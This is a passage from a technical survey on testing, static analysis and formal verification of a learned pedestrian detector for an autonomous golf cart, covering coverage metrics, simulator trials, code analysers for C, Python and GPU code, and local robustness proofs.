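A later criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), has no threshold. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. For a layer with *m* neurons, it adds up the absolute covariances of all pairs of neurons, including each neuron's variance, and divides by *m*²:

NLC of a layer = (1/*m*²) · Σ |cov(*nᵢ*, *nⱼ*)|

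The total is the sum over all layers. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this total can fall when engineers add tests. If two inputs make a neuron output +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

NLC's designers had proposed ignoring any input that doesn't raise the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. With +10 and −10 first, the other two inputs add nothing and the value stays at 100. With +5 and −5 first, all four count and the value ends at 62.5. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images for real classifiers, the value varied by up to 10.42%. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case. Finally, they found that NLC has no maximum, so an engineer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

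### Does coverage predict fault finding?

*DeepXplore* (2017) used neuron coverage to guide a search for inputs on which similar networks disagree, and its success made the measure popular. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that this success was probably due to the search itself rather than to neuron coverage. Such searches look for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a network err, and they find them with or without high coverage.

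Harel-Canada and colleagues tested directly whether higher neuron coverage goes with images that fool a network more often. They modified two standard methods for making adversarial examples to raise neuron coverage as well, and generated 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images for eight networks, including two that steer a car. Of 64 comparisons between coverage and the rate at which the images fooled the network, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation and 33 showed a negative one. In 44 comparisons, higher coverage went with less natural images. The researchers warned against generating tests simply to increase neuron coverage, but did not call it useless.

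*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), the newest large experiment, tested seven coverage criteria on five language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, so most of the increase came from novelty rather than faults. Using coverage to guide test generation produced about 3% to 5% more adversarial examples. The criteria were better at measuring variety, tracking the diversity of inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance of categories in 30. These results resemble the earlier ones for images, though image detectors may behave differently.

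Defenders of coverage object to the way these experiments define a fault. Kim and colleagues, who criticise NLC but not coverage in general, argue that coverage and fault finding are different properties, because a test set of only unusual cases can expose many faults while covering little of the network's normal behaviour. They propose comparing criteria on many kinds of fault, including deliberately inserted ones. In a small experiment, they made 101 faulty versions of an image classifier. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and slightly altered images exposed 46, although the alterations had not changed any of the original classifier's answers. Images can thus be useful for testing even if they cause no error in the current classifier.

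*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence for the defence, although it supports measures other than neuron coverage. The most successful was the mutation score, for which engineers make many slightly damaged copies of the network and count how many the test set can distinguish from the original. Two others also worked well. One measures how far the test inputs lie from the training inputs in terms of the neurons' outputs, and the other counts how many combinations of learned image features the test set contains.

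For each of several image classifiers, the team used the training data to fit a curve that links a test set's score to the share of faults it finds, then predicted that share for new test sets. The predictions from the mutation score followed the true values closely, with an *R*² of at least 0.94 (1 would be perfect) and an average error of about 9 percentage points. Predictions from the other two measures had errors of 17 and 18 points.

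The fitting is essential because the shape of the curve differs greatly between networks, so a mutation score of 0.8 may be good for one detector and poor for another. The predictions also hold only for inputs that resemble the training data, so they would not reveal that both the training and test sets lack wheelchair users. The measures are not easy to apply either. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which practitioners described existing metrics and tools as hard to use, and offers software that runs several of them in the same way.

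For the golf cart, low neuron coverage may indicate that the test images are too similar, but high coverage is weak evidence of anything. To find out whether the test set includes wheelchair users at dusk, the engineers should count the images that show them.

### The golf cart in a simulator

Recorded images can't test how the cart responds when a person steps out, because the images don't change when the cart brakes. Driving on real roads can test this, but Bloomfield and colleagues cite an estimate that autonomous cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their safety. Engineers therefore use simulation, which lets them stage collisions without hurting anyone.

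The TIGARS team tested the golf cart early in its development, in two settings. The first was ViViD, a fully virtual road where the engineers could place vehicles and pedestrians and inject sensor failures. The second was a laboratory where the real cart ran on rollers. Testing real hardware in an artificial environment is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. The engineers took normal scenarios from the design specification, and scenarios for failure, misuse and performance limits from a safety analysis.

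Timing caused most of the trouble in ViViD. The simulated lidar was too slow at full detail, so the team kept only the part of its view within 15 degrees of straight ahead, which they judged did not affect their test cases. Even a very powerful computer could process only about 57 seconds of sensor data per minute, so the delay accumulated and would reach half a minute by the end of a ten-minute run. The cart travels 15 metres, twice its stopping distance, in the three seconds lost each minute.

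The length of the program's processing cycle also changed from one test to the next, which made the tests unrepeatable. The engineers tried to align the time stamps of the lidar and object detector with the slowest input, but this solved only part of the problem. A simulator with strict real-time execution would have solved it, but they considered that impractical with off-the-shelf software.

Unrepeatable runs undermine regression testing, in which engineers repeat old tests after a change to see whether anything has stopped working. Suppose the cart stops before reaching the virtual pedestrian in one run, but hits the pedestrian when the test is repeated after a software update. The update may be at fault, or the simulator may have delivered the images later than in the earlier run.

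The problem persists in newer simulators. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes a search that raised 412 alarms about differences in driving behaviour, 53 of which (12.9%) disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs and took the median result. Repetition can remove random false alarms, but it would not correct a consistent delay in the simulator.

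### The golf cart in the laboratory

In the laboratory, the engineers placed printed panels of a person or a car in front of the cart. The room was small, so they reduced the speeds and distance thresholds in proportion. The wiring documents were incomplete, so they had to connect the cart's communication system by trial and error. With nothing in front of it, the cart accelerated to its target speed and held it, as planned.

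The tests with a vehicle ahead went badly. The panel showed the back of a car on a blank white background, and YOLO often labelled the whole panel a "bed". It also labelled some of the laboratory equipment a "fridge". It often gave "car" as another answer for the panel, but with lower confidence. The engineers suggested printing the car on a picture of a road, which would make the test fairer. Their other suggestion was to ignore "bed" and take the next answer. This would change the product, and would help on the road only if the detector confuses real cars with beds.

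Three problems appeared in the laboratory that had never occurred in ViViD:

- The detector seldom recognised the vehicle ahead, which made the tests of following behaviour almost impossible.
- After a single brake instruction, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely.
- The lidar failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, or misjudged its distance.

The second problem was an undocumented feature of the golf cart, which mattered because the distance measurements were unsteady. A stationary object at a safe distance sometimes appeared too close in a single image, which was enough to stop the cart. The engineers proposed that the cart should brake only after several brake signals in a row. The added delay needs its own safety argument. At 30 images per second, waiting for a fifth signal adds 0.13 seconds, in which the cart travels about 0.7 metres at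 full speed.

The third problem affected the guard, since the lidar was there to cover the blind spot. The engineers moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it, which allowed the test to continue but left the safety question at the original position unresolved. The lidar's log also showed that the cart should have braked much earlier than it did, and the team had not yet found the cause.

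Bloomfield and colleagues attribute the three problems to differences between the assumed and actual behaviour of purchased equipment, not to the control algorithm that ViViD was meant to test. Both settings revealed one common fault, a wide scatter in the stereo camera's measurements of distance to close objects. But the laboratory also distorted results, because the distance sensors were fairly accurate over their intended range and became erratic when the engineers shortened the distances to fit the room. The team concluded that many of the findings had nothing to do with machine learning and instead reduced their confidence in the test equipment, so even a test with the expected result was hard to trust.

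### How closely artificial images resemble real ones

A failure on an artificial image matters only if the detector would also fail on a real one. One way to measure how much artificial images differ from real ones is to have people rate them. In *AutoMT* (2025), people rated 118 generated driving scenes for consistency with the originals, and 64.5% of the scenes scored above "neutral". Viewers described some of the others as blurry and unnaturally smooth.

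*DILLEMA* (2025) shows why the engineers should check the failures separately. It uses generative AI to alter images while keeping the object that a classifier should recognise. In a random sample of 300 altered images, people recognised the correct object in 99.7%. Among the images that the classifier got wrong, people considered only 82.7% valid, so roughly one apparent failure in six came from an invalid image. Invalid images are rare overall but more common among the failures, because a classifier is likely to get them wrong.

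Automatic filters can introduce the opposite error. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*, which tests vehicles that share their sensor data, discards a scene if no single vehicle's detector can find the altered object. This is reasonable for testing how well the vehicles combine their detections. The golf cart has only one camera detector, so the same filter would delete every artificial pedestrian that the detector misses.

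Human ratings are also an indirect measure because, as Kim and colleagues note, two images can look almost the same to a person and still produce very different outputs inside a network. The cart's engineers can measure the gap between simulated and real images for their own detector by photographing a dummy at marked positions on the site, building the same scenes in the simulator, and comparing the detector's scores for each pair. If the dummy at 10 metres scores 0.90 in the simulator and 0.60 in the photograph, the simulator makes the detector look safer than it is. The comparison would also show if a panel were labelled "bed" in the laboratory and "car" in ViViD, before anyone relied on either result.

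### Comparing the trained and deployed models

Most tests run on the trained model, because a desktop computer can process thousands of images quickly. The results apply to the cart only if the deployed model behaves the same way. Differential testing can check this, with the trained model as the reference:

1. Record a hash of the weights file and of the compiled program, and install the program on the cart's own computer with its normal power settings.
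2. Give both models exactly the same array of numbers and compare their raw outputs, using a tolerance fixed in advance.
3. Match the final boxes one by one, and list every pedestrian that the deployed model has lost or gained.
4. Repeat the comparison from the raw camera image, so that it includes the resizing code on each side.
5. Trace every difference that rounding can't explain to the first step where the two calculations diverge.

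The inputs should include the whole test set, plus extra images that the trained model scores close to the acceptance threshold. Crowded scenes test the box filter, and black or overexposed images produce extreme values that ordinary scenes don't. The engineers should also run many images in succession without restarting the program, because the PyTorch compiler fault that turned 6 into 5 appeared only on the fifth call.

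It is better to test the chain with two comparisons, because a single tolerance for the whole chain would have to be loose enough to allow for quantisation, and would then let compiler faults through. The first comparison, between the trained model and its 8-bit version before compilation, shows how quantisation changes the detections. The second, between the 8-bit version and the compiled program, can be much stricter, and can require identical results from layers that use whole numbers.

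For layers that keep floating-point numbers, the engineers can estimate normal rounding error by running the reference in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. If the scores never differ by more than 0.0001, a tolerance of 0.001 allows for numbers being added in a different order. With an acceptance threshold of 0.50, a fall in a pedestrian's score from 0.5004 to 0.4998 is within the tolerance, but the pedestrian disappears from the output. Rounding explains such a loss, but the engineers still have to count it. A fall from 0.90 to 0.30 points to a fault, even if it happens in only one image.

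Comparing the average detection rates is not enough. Suppose both models look for the same 10,000 pedestrians:

| | Deployed model finds | Deployed model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model finds | 9,850 | 50 | 9,900 |
| Trained model misses | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

Both models detect 99.0% of pedestrians, but their results differ for 100 people. Suppose the 50 pedestrians the deployed model no longer detects are all among the 400 in the test set who were walking at dusk, and the 50 it newly detects were all walking in daylight. The detection rate at dusk has then fallen by 12.5 percentage points, but the overall rate is unchanged because the gains in daylight offset the losses.

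Bloomfield and colleagues observed a similar effect when they retrained a network that detects attacks in computer traffic. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. Retraining changes a network far more than compilation should, but in both cases the average can hide new errors. Bloomfield and colleagues add that these errors may matter even when the average improves, if the network had been compensating for a weakness in another sensor. On the cart, if the camera stopped detecting a pedestrian whom the lidar had never detected, both sensors would miss that pedestrian.

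A pedestrian whom both models miss leaves no difference to find, so the engineers also need to score the deployed model against the labels.

### Conventional tests for the supporting code

Several established dynamic analysis methods work on the supporting code as they do on other software, because they don't require knowing the correct boxes. A memory checker monitors a running program and reports when it reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. Suppose the box filter has space for 100 boxes and a school class produces 120. The extra boxes may overwrite other data without crashing the program, but the checker reports the first bad write. The checker can catch this error only if some test contains enough people, which is one reason to measure the code's branch coverage.

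Fuzzing also applies to learned sensors. For the cart, the engineers would send damaged image files, truncated lidar messages and corrupted weights files to the code that reads them. The oracle is simply that the program must reject bad data without crashing, hanging or passing nonsense to the network. Fuzzing works particularly well with a memory checker, which exposes faults that would otherwise go unnoticed.

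Engineers need to measure timing on the cart's own computer after it has run long enough to heat up, since many processors slow down when hot. A typical detector performs the same arithmetic for every image, so its time varies little, but the box filter takes longer when there are more boxes. If it compares every pair, 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 boxes need 499,500. The engineers should therefore measure the time from camera to brake command with crowded scenes and with every other program on the cart running. The longest time they observe is only a lower bound on the longest possible time, because a slower combination of conditions may not have occurred during the tests.

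## Static analysis of the code around the network

A memory checker finds the overflow in the list of boxes only if a test image contains more than 100 people. A static analyser can find it without any image, because it computes from the code which values each variable could take.

### Following a variable through a box filter

The C routine below is the first step of the cart's box filter. It keeps the boxes that score above the acceptance threshold. The network supplies up to 1,000 raw boxes, but the list of kept boxes has room for only 100.

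```c
Box kept[100];

int filter(const Box raw[1000], int n) {   /* n is at most 1000 */
    int k = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (raw[i].score > 0.50) {
            kept[k] = raw[i];
            k = k + 1;
        }
    }
    return k;
}
```

The places in `kept` have the numbers 0 to 99. C does not check the number at run time, so a write to place 100 silently overwrites whatever comes next in memory. An analyser finds the fault as follows:

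1. Before the loop, `k` is exactly 0.
2. The analyser has no image and therefore no scores, so it allows for both outcomes of the comparison. After the first pass, `k` lies between 0 and 1.
3. After the second pass, `k` lies between 0 and 2. Instead of repeating this 1,000 times, the analyser detects that the upper end keeps rising and removes the upper limit.
4. At `kept[k]`, it compares the range of `k` with 0 to 99. The range is wider, so it raises an alarm.

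The engineers can repair the routine by adding `k < 100` to the condition. Inside the braces, `k` then lies between 0 and 99, and the analyser proves the write safe for every possible image. If they write `k <= 100` by mistake, the range is 0 to 100 and the analyser still raises the alarm. A test would expose that error only if its scene produced at least 101 detections.

Now suppose an earlier line limits `n` to 100. The original routine is then safe, because `k` can never overtake `i`. A simple analyser still raises the alarm, because it stores a separate range for each variable and does not record how they are related. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe analyses that need more computation but can prove the write safe, because they also track linear relations between variables, such as *k* ≤ *i*. Astrée, the analyser that Airbus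 uses, combines more than 40 ways of describing values and handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms.

These tools are based on abstract interpretation, a theory from the 1970s that researchers now also apply to the weights of networks. The analysis is sound if its ranges include every value that can occur, even if they also include values that never do. Urban and Miné point out that a real tool is often sound only for part of a programming language, or only under assumptions that someone must check by other means.

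### Provers and bug finders

MathWorks sells two analysers for C and C++ under the name Polyspace. Its *Differences Between Polyspace Bug Finder and Polyspace Code Prover* explains that Code Prover examines every operation of certain kinds, such as every array access and every division. It marks an operation green if it proves that the error cannot occur, red if the error is certain, and orange if it can prove neither. Bug Finder is faster and looks for more than 300 kinds of defect, compared with about 30 run-time errors for Code Prover. For example, it reports `if (a = b)`, which is legal C but usually a mistyped comparison. Bug Finder is designed to raise few false alarms, and it can miss errors.

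In an assurance case, a green mark on `kept[k]` supports the claim that the list cannot overflow. The absence of a Bug Finder report is only weak evidence for that claim, and MathWorks itself warns that a bug-finding tool is not sufficient for critical components.

Green marks, too, hold only under the conditions that the engineers gave the tool. If the engineers declared that `n` never exceeds 100 and a new network supplies 1,000 boxes, the proof no longer applies. After an orange mark, Code Prover analyses only the executions in which that operation did not fail. After an orange division by *x*, for example, it assumes that *x* is not zero. Engineers should therefore resolve the orange marks before they rely on the green ones further down.

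### What Bug Finder reported about YOLO

The TIGARS engineers ran Bug Finder, not Code Prover, on YOLO's C and C++ code. They analysed the main program and the libraries for training, image handling and matrix arithmetic. They also included NVIDIA's code for running YOLO on a graphics processor and other outside code for reading a webcam, to look for faults that arise when parts of a program run at once.

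The engineers also checked the code against the mandatory rules of MISRA C:2012, a set of coding guidelines for C in critical systems. The table gives their findings and the effects they considered possible.

| Finding | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Unsafe handling of files and buffers | An attacker reaches system files or overwrites memory |
| Memory leaks, such as files left open and temporary data never released | Unpredictable behaviour, crashes or corrupted data |
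| Many unchecked calls to `free()` | The network loads wrong but plausible weights |
| Possible divisions by zero in the training code, including the cost calculation | A crash, if the system trains while in use |
| Breaches of MISRA rule 21.17 | YOLO crashes or fails to start when a configuration file is corrupt |
| Breaches of MISRA rule 21.18 | Memory leaks |
| Conflicting access to one image buffer | A corrupted display, or missed, misclassified or phantom objects |

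The calls to `free()`, which releases a block of memory for reuse, are the most worrying for a pedestrian detector. If the program frees the block that holds one layer's weights too early, the next allocation, perhaps for a camera image, may reuse that block and overwrite the weights with pixel values. The program keeps multiplying with them because pixel values are valid numbers.

Both MISRA rules concern access outside an array. The first, described in MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 Rule 21.17*, forbids string functions from reading or writing beyond the arrays they work on. A program breaks this rule if it copies a 40-character layer name from a configuration file into a 32-character array. Rule 21.18 requires the size given to a memory or string function to be no larger than the smallest array involved. According to MathWorks, a breach can cause reads or writes beyond that array. Such a write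 is more serious than the leaks that Bloomfield and colleagues mention, because it can change other data.

The shared image buffer was part of a demonstration that displays a live webcam stream. The engineers assumed that someone might use the demonstration to show a driver what the classifier had found. If one part of the program refills the buffer while another reads it, the network may receive the top of one image and the bottom of the next. At 30 images per second the halves nearly match, so one mixed image probably does little harm. Bloomfield and colleagues also note that the danger may depend on whether the same failure recurs.

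For the MISRA breaches, they recommend that any system using YOLO check that YOLO is still running and move to a safe state if it has stopped. This protects against crashes, but a detector with overwritten weights keeps running and passes the check.

The published results list kinds of fault but do not count them or separate confirmed faults from false alarms. They show that conventional tools work on this code, and Bloomfield and colleagues judged that repairs could make the code more robust without changing what it does. The team did not measure whether any fault altered a detection, and left a structured walkthrough of the affected functions as the next step.

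### From a memory fault to a missed pedestrian

The effect of a bad value in a network is difficult to trace. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, explain that the purpose of an array in a conventional program is usually clear, so an engineer can work out what a bad value would do. In a network, the consequence depends on how sensitive the network is to that value.

If the code reads one place past the end of the image array, the error affects one of 921,600 numbers and probably changes no box. If the same error occurs in a list of 64 offsets, each of which a layer adds to a whole grid of results, the stray value shifts every result in one grid.

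If the stray value is NaN, the whole grid becomes NaN. Many programs compute the next step as "*x* if *x* is greater than 0, otherwise 0". Any such comparison with NaN is false, so the grid turns into zeros and the network continues without the grid's information. A pedestrian's score might then fall from 0.90 to 0.88 or to 0.30, depending on what that grid contributed, and no one can tell which from the code. Some NaN errors do have visible effects. Khlaaf and Ryan cite a robotics system in which a NaN caused uncontrolled acceleration.

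The cart's engineers could introduce each fault deliberately, run the test set and count the detection boxes that change. But the effect of a misused `free()` depends on what occupies the memory at that moment, so a run without changes is only weak evidence that the fault is harmless. Fixing the call usually takes less work than finding out how it affects the detections.

### Python in 2020 and since

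In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that no static analysis of Python existed beyond simple linters, which check style and look for suspicious patterns. They attributed this mainly to low demand, because safety-critical industries had avoided Python, and to Python's dynamic typing. A name in Python can refer to a list at one moment and a number the next, so an analyser must first work out what type of value each variable holds.

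The judgement was too sweeping even then. *Static Value Analysis of Python Programs by Abstract Interpretation* (Fromherz, Ouadjaout and Miné, 2018) had already applied the theory behind Astrée to Python, and type checkers such as Mypy and Google's Pytype existed. A type checker compares how a program uses each value with the value's type, which it infers or takes from hints in the code. If the box filter returns `None` when it finds nobody, and the next function takes the length of the result, a checker with suitable hints reports the mismatch before anyone runs the program. It would not report swapped red and blue channels, because both versions of the image are arrays of numbers. Bloomfield and colleagues noted that Python has type hints but does not enforce them at run time.

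The best-documented sound analyser for Python is Mopsa, from Sorbonne University. Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné ran it on 14 small programs with 9,294 lines in total (*Value and Allocation Sensitivity in Static Python Analyses*, 2020). When it tracked values as well as types, instead of types alone, the number of alarms fell from 2,924 to 392 and the running time rose from four minutes to 13. Alarms about positions in lists fell from 2,214 to 228, while alarms about types stayed at 59.

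The remaining 392 alarms amount to one for every 24 lines. Monat and colleagues do not say how many were false, so an engineer would have to inspect each one. Their analysis also did not support some Python features, including recursive functions and `super`, and raised a separate alarm wherever one appeared. A PyTorch network normally begins with a call to `super`, so this version of the analysis could not have given a sound result for a typical detector.

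*An Executable Structural Operational Formal Semantics for Python* (2021) reports a wider check, in which Mopsa passed 138 tests of Python's language rules, failed 106 and reached no verdict on 292. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because an analyser that deliberately allows for impossible values can fail a test without being wrong. But the tests without a verdict, more than half of the total, indicate how much of Python Mopsa did not yet cover.

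Python programs also do most of their heavy arithmetic in libraries written in C. Bloomfield and colleagues argued that Python prevents overflow, which is true of its ordinary integers but not of numbers passed into C. NumPy, the standard array library, usually stores pixels as 8-bit numbers. If augmentation code brightens such an array by 100, a pixel of 200 becomes 44 instead of 300, and the brightest parts of the image turn dark without warning.

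In *A Multilanguage Static Analysis of Python Programs with Native C Extensions* (2021), Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné extended the Mopsa tool to follow a program from Python into C and back. They found C code in one in five of the 200 most downloaded Python libraries on GitHub. They analysed the test programs of six libraries, the largest with about 5,800 lines, in less than five minutes each. Mopsa could handle 432 of the 562 tests. Depending on the library, it proved between 79.9% and 99.6% of the checked C operations safe, and between 93.2% and 100% of the Python ones.

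Even when Mopsa proves a high percentage of checks, a lot of work can remain. For a library that stores arrays of bits, 5.4% of 21,070 Python checks remained unproved, or about 1,140. Mopsa proved only 450 of the 1,419 assertions that the libraries' developers had written about correct results. It is designed to rule out run-time errors, and proving that a result is correct is harder.

*Try-Mopsa* (2025) still lists Python and C among the supported languages, so the 2020 judgement is out of date for Python as a language. It is still nearly true for learned sensors, because the experiments cover a few thousand lines at a time and the team avoided applications with large dependencies such as NumPy, which almost every detector's Python code uses.

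### Tensor shapes

Other tools check less but work on real machine-learning code. *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors in Deep Neural Network Training Code* (Jhoo, Park and colleagues, 2021) presents PyTea, which tracks only tensor shapes. A layer that multiplies its input by an 80 × 10 matrix needs an input with 80 columns. If the previous layer produces 120, the program crashes. PyTea follows each possible path through the code, collects these shape requirements and passes them to the theorem prover Z3, which looks for an input that violates one.

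Some shape errors appear only after hours of training. For example, 1,000 images divided into batches of 64 make 15 full batches and a last batch of 40. A network that accepts only batches of exactly 64 crashes on the last one. PyTea checks both a full batch and a smaller one.

Branches in the code could create too many paths to analyze. A network with 24 blocks that each choose at random between two routes has about 16.8 million paths. If both routes through a block produce tensors of the same shape and have no other effect on the analysis, PyTea follows only one of them.

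Jhoo and colleagues tested PyTea on the 11 official PyTorch example projects, with and without a planted shape error. It handled six unmodified and three after changes to the code, and it failed on two that relied on unsupported libraries. An earlier tool handled none of the 11 unmodified. Each of PyTea's nine successful analyses took at most 2.4 seconds. PyTea also found a real weakness in one project, which assumed that every image file had three colour channels and would have crashed on a black-and-white photograph.

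The team saw no false alarms or missed errors in these experiments, but both are possible, so they call PyTea a bug finder rather than a verifier. For example, PyTea can miss an error when the shape of one tensor depends on the values in another.

A newer approach puts tensor sizes into a programming language's types. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (2026) gives the example of multiplying a matrix *A* by the matrix formed by stacking *B*, *C* and *B* again. If *B* has two rows and *C* has three, the stack has seven, so *A* must have seven columns. A compiler for a language with suitable types can reject any other width before the program runs, but engineers must write the program in such a language.

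Most shape errors cause a crash, so these tools save training time more than they expose silent faults. But PyTorch accepts some mismatched shapes by design. If the training code subtracts a row of 64 labels from a column of 64 predictions, PyTorch stretches both and returns 4,096 differences instead of 64, so training compares each prediction with every label. A checker that flags only operations that would crash misses this error.

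### Leaks from the test set

An analyser can also trace where each value comes from, which helps to detect leakage between training and test data. Suppose a script subtracts the average brightness of all the images from each one before splitting them into a training set and a test set. The test images have then influenced the training images. An analyser that traces the average can report this, and the repair is to split the images before computing the average.

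In this example the leak is small. It matters more if a script tries 20 acceptance thresholds on the test set, keeps the best and reports its score on the same images. An analyser can detect the path from the test labels to the threshold if everything happens in one program, but not if an engineer reads the 20 scores and types the best threshold into a settings file.

The analyser also cannot detect when a random split puts near-identical images in both the training and test sets, because the same code would be correct for unrelated photographs.

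In 2021, Urban and Miné wrote that there were few formal methods for data preparation. One exception was an analysis that finds input data a program never uses. It could reveal, for example, a script that opens a second file of labels and then ignores it. They listed detecting reused and duplicated data as future work.

### Analysing PyTorch itself

The tools discussed so far examine programs that use a framework. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Rise From The Ashes*, searched for faults in PyTorch's own source, which is written in Python, C++ and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for graphics processors. They compared two conventional analysers with PHOENIX, their tool based on a large language model:

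| Tool | Languages | Alarms | Real faults | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Python | 172 | 1 | 99.4% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | C, C++, CUDA | 218 | 0 | 100% |
| PHOENIX | Python, C++, CUDA | 36 | 31 | 13.9% |

Many PyTorch faults arise where a tensor passes from one language to another. The Python code may guarantee that a tensor is one-dimensional, for example, while the C++ code never checks it. Bandit analyses only the Python and cannot follow the tensor further, and the Clang analyser has no access to the Python guarantee. Bandit is also designed to find security problems, so its poor result here does not make it useless for that purpose.

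PHOENIX starts from 40 past PyTorch repairs and 16 general categories of software weakness. Its language model summarises each one, retrieves related code, and describes how properties such as a tensor's shape pass from one programming language to another. It then looks for places where the receiving code relies on something the sending code does not guarantee. Without the retrieved code, the share of false alarms rose to 60%.

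PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 of the 31 faults and accepted 20 of the team's repairs. One fault silently gave wrong gradients, the numbers that determine how training shifts the weights. It affected averaging over three-dimensional data in a particular memory layout. To find where an example's data begins, the code should have multiplied depth, height, width and channels, but it left out the depth. With a depth of 4, a height and width of 10, and 8 channels, the second example begins at position 3,200. The code didn't crash because it started reading at 800, a valid position inside the first example's data.

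PHOENIX is a bug finder, so code without alarms may still contain faults. In the same study, two fuzzers found 20 faults between them, and PHOENIX found only one of those. The three tools together found 50, which is a good reason to use both static analysis and testing on a framework.

### Code on the graphics processor

A graphics processor runs the same short program in thousands of threads at once, which creates faults that ordinary C code doesn't have. Suppose the cart's box filter gives each raw box its own thread. Every thread with a high enough score reads a shared counter, writes its box to that place in the list and adds 1 to the counter. If two threads both read 12 before either updates the counter, both write to place 12, and one pedestrian's box is overwritten. This fault, called a data race, may happen once in many thousands of images, and repeating the test may not reproduce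 it.

To find a race, an analyser has to consider what any two threads could do at the same time. It can cover all 523,776 pairs of 1,024 threads at once by reasoning about two threads with arbitrary, different numbers and checking whether both could write to the same place. In this code they could, and the usual fix is an atomic operation, which reads and increases the counter in one indivisible step.

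Out-of-range access often happens because threads start in groups. With groups of 256, a program needs four groups to process 1,000 boxes, so it starts 1,024 threads. The code must make the last 24 do nothing. If the programmer forgets this, those threads read past the end of the array. Range tracking finds the error easily, because thread numbers run from 0 to 1,023 and the array's last index is 999.

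A wrong limit is harder to spot than a missing one. In PyTorch's code for sharing memory between processors, Yang and colleagues found a check that should have divided the memory size by the product of the bytes per signal and the number of processes. The check lacked parentheses, so it divided by the first and multiplied by the second. With 2,048 bytes, 4 bytes per signal and 8 processes, the correct limit is 64 channels, but the code allowed 4,096. A test would have needed a particular arrangement of several processors to trigger the fault.

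Much of a detector's arithmetic takes place in libraries such as NVIDIA's cuDNN, which the company distributes only in compiled form, so a source-code analyser cannot examine it. Engineers can supply a stub for each library function, a short description of what it does, and the analyser checks the surrounding code against the stubs. It can establish that the cart's program passes arrays of the right size, but not that the library stays within their bounds. Monat and colleagues warn that stubs take time to write and weaken soundness, because a stub may be wrong and the real code goes unexamined.

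### Rewriting the deployed code

Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers to consider rewriting deployed safety-critical code if no suitable Python tools exist. The tools that have appeared since 2020 do not yet handle a complete detector, so the advice still applies, but only to the software on the vehicle. Rewriting PyTorch would be an enormous project, and the cart does not need PyTorch once it has the deployed model.

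Engineers could realistically rewrite the code that resizes images, checks time stamps and filters boxes, perhaps in a few thousand lines of C, a size that sound analysers handle routinely. Urban and Miné describe how the aircraft industry combines Astrée and Frama-C on such code. In that work, automatic provers settled 95% of Frama-C's proof obligations. If the cart's code produced 2,000 obligations at the same rate, engineers would have to help prove about 100.

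Rewriting the code in C also carries risks. A Python program stops with an error when it reads past the end of a list, but a C program may continue with whatever data it reads, so C code that nobody analyses can be more dangerous than the Python it replaced. The new resizing code may also differ slightly from the version used in training, so the engineers would have to compare the two on the whole test set.

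The code that does the network's arithmetic is the hardest part to replace. Plain C avoids the closed library but is too slow for a full-size camera detector, so most teams will keep the library. The sensible compromise is to rewrite and analyse the code on either side of the library, check everything that passes in and out of it, and rely on tests of the deployed model for the rest.

If all of this succeeds, the engineers can claim that the analysed code loads the weights, prepares the image and filters the boxes without certain kinds of error. The claim does not cover what the network detects with those weights. A sound analysis that allows for any weights would give the same result if every weight in the file were zero, even though a detector with those weights could not distinguish a pedestrian from an empty path.

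## Formal verification of the network

Proving anything about a detector's output requires a tool that accounts for the network's weights, such as a neural network verifier. The verifier takes the trained model, a set of inputs and a property that the output should have. It proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

### Local robustness

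Nobody can write a rule for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, so most proofs start from one labelled image. A network is locally robust at that image if its answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance. Take a classifier that gives each category *j* a score *f*(*x*, *j*) for an image *x*, and an image *a* that it correctly puts in category *c*. Local robustness at *a*, for a distance ε, means that

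*f*(*x*, *c*) > *f*(*x*, *j*) for every *j* other than *c*, and for every *x* with |*xᵢ* − *aᵢ*| ≤ ε in every position *i*.

Each number in the image may rise or fall by up to ε, independently of the others. Researchers usually scale brightness from 0 to 1, so ε = 1/255 allows a change of one level on the 0-to-255 scale. For the cart's detector, the condition on the scores could be that at least one box around the pedestrian keeps a "person" score above 0.50.

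If each of the 921,600 numbers in a camera image can go up or down one level or stay the same, there are 3⁹²¹⁶⁰⁰ possible images. Testing can't cover them all, so a verifier has to analyze the whole set at once.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Many image networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Here is a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

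*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1.

Suppose *y* is the score of a wrong category, and the right category always scores more than 1.5. If *y* never exceeds 1.5, the answer can't change. This property holds because *y* is the absolute value of *x* and never exceeds 1, but not every method can prove it.

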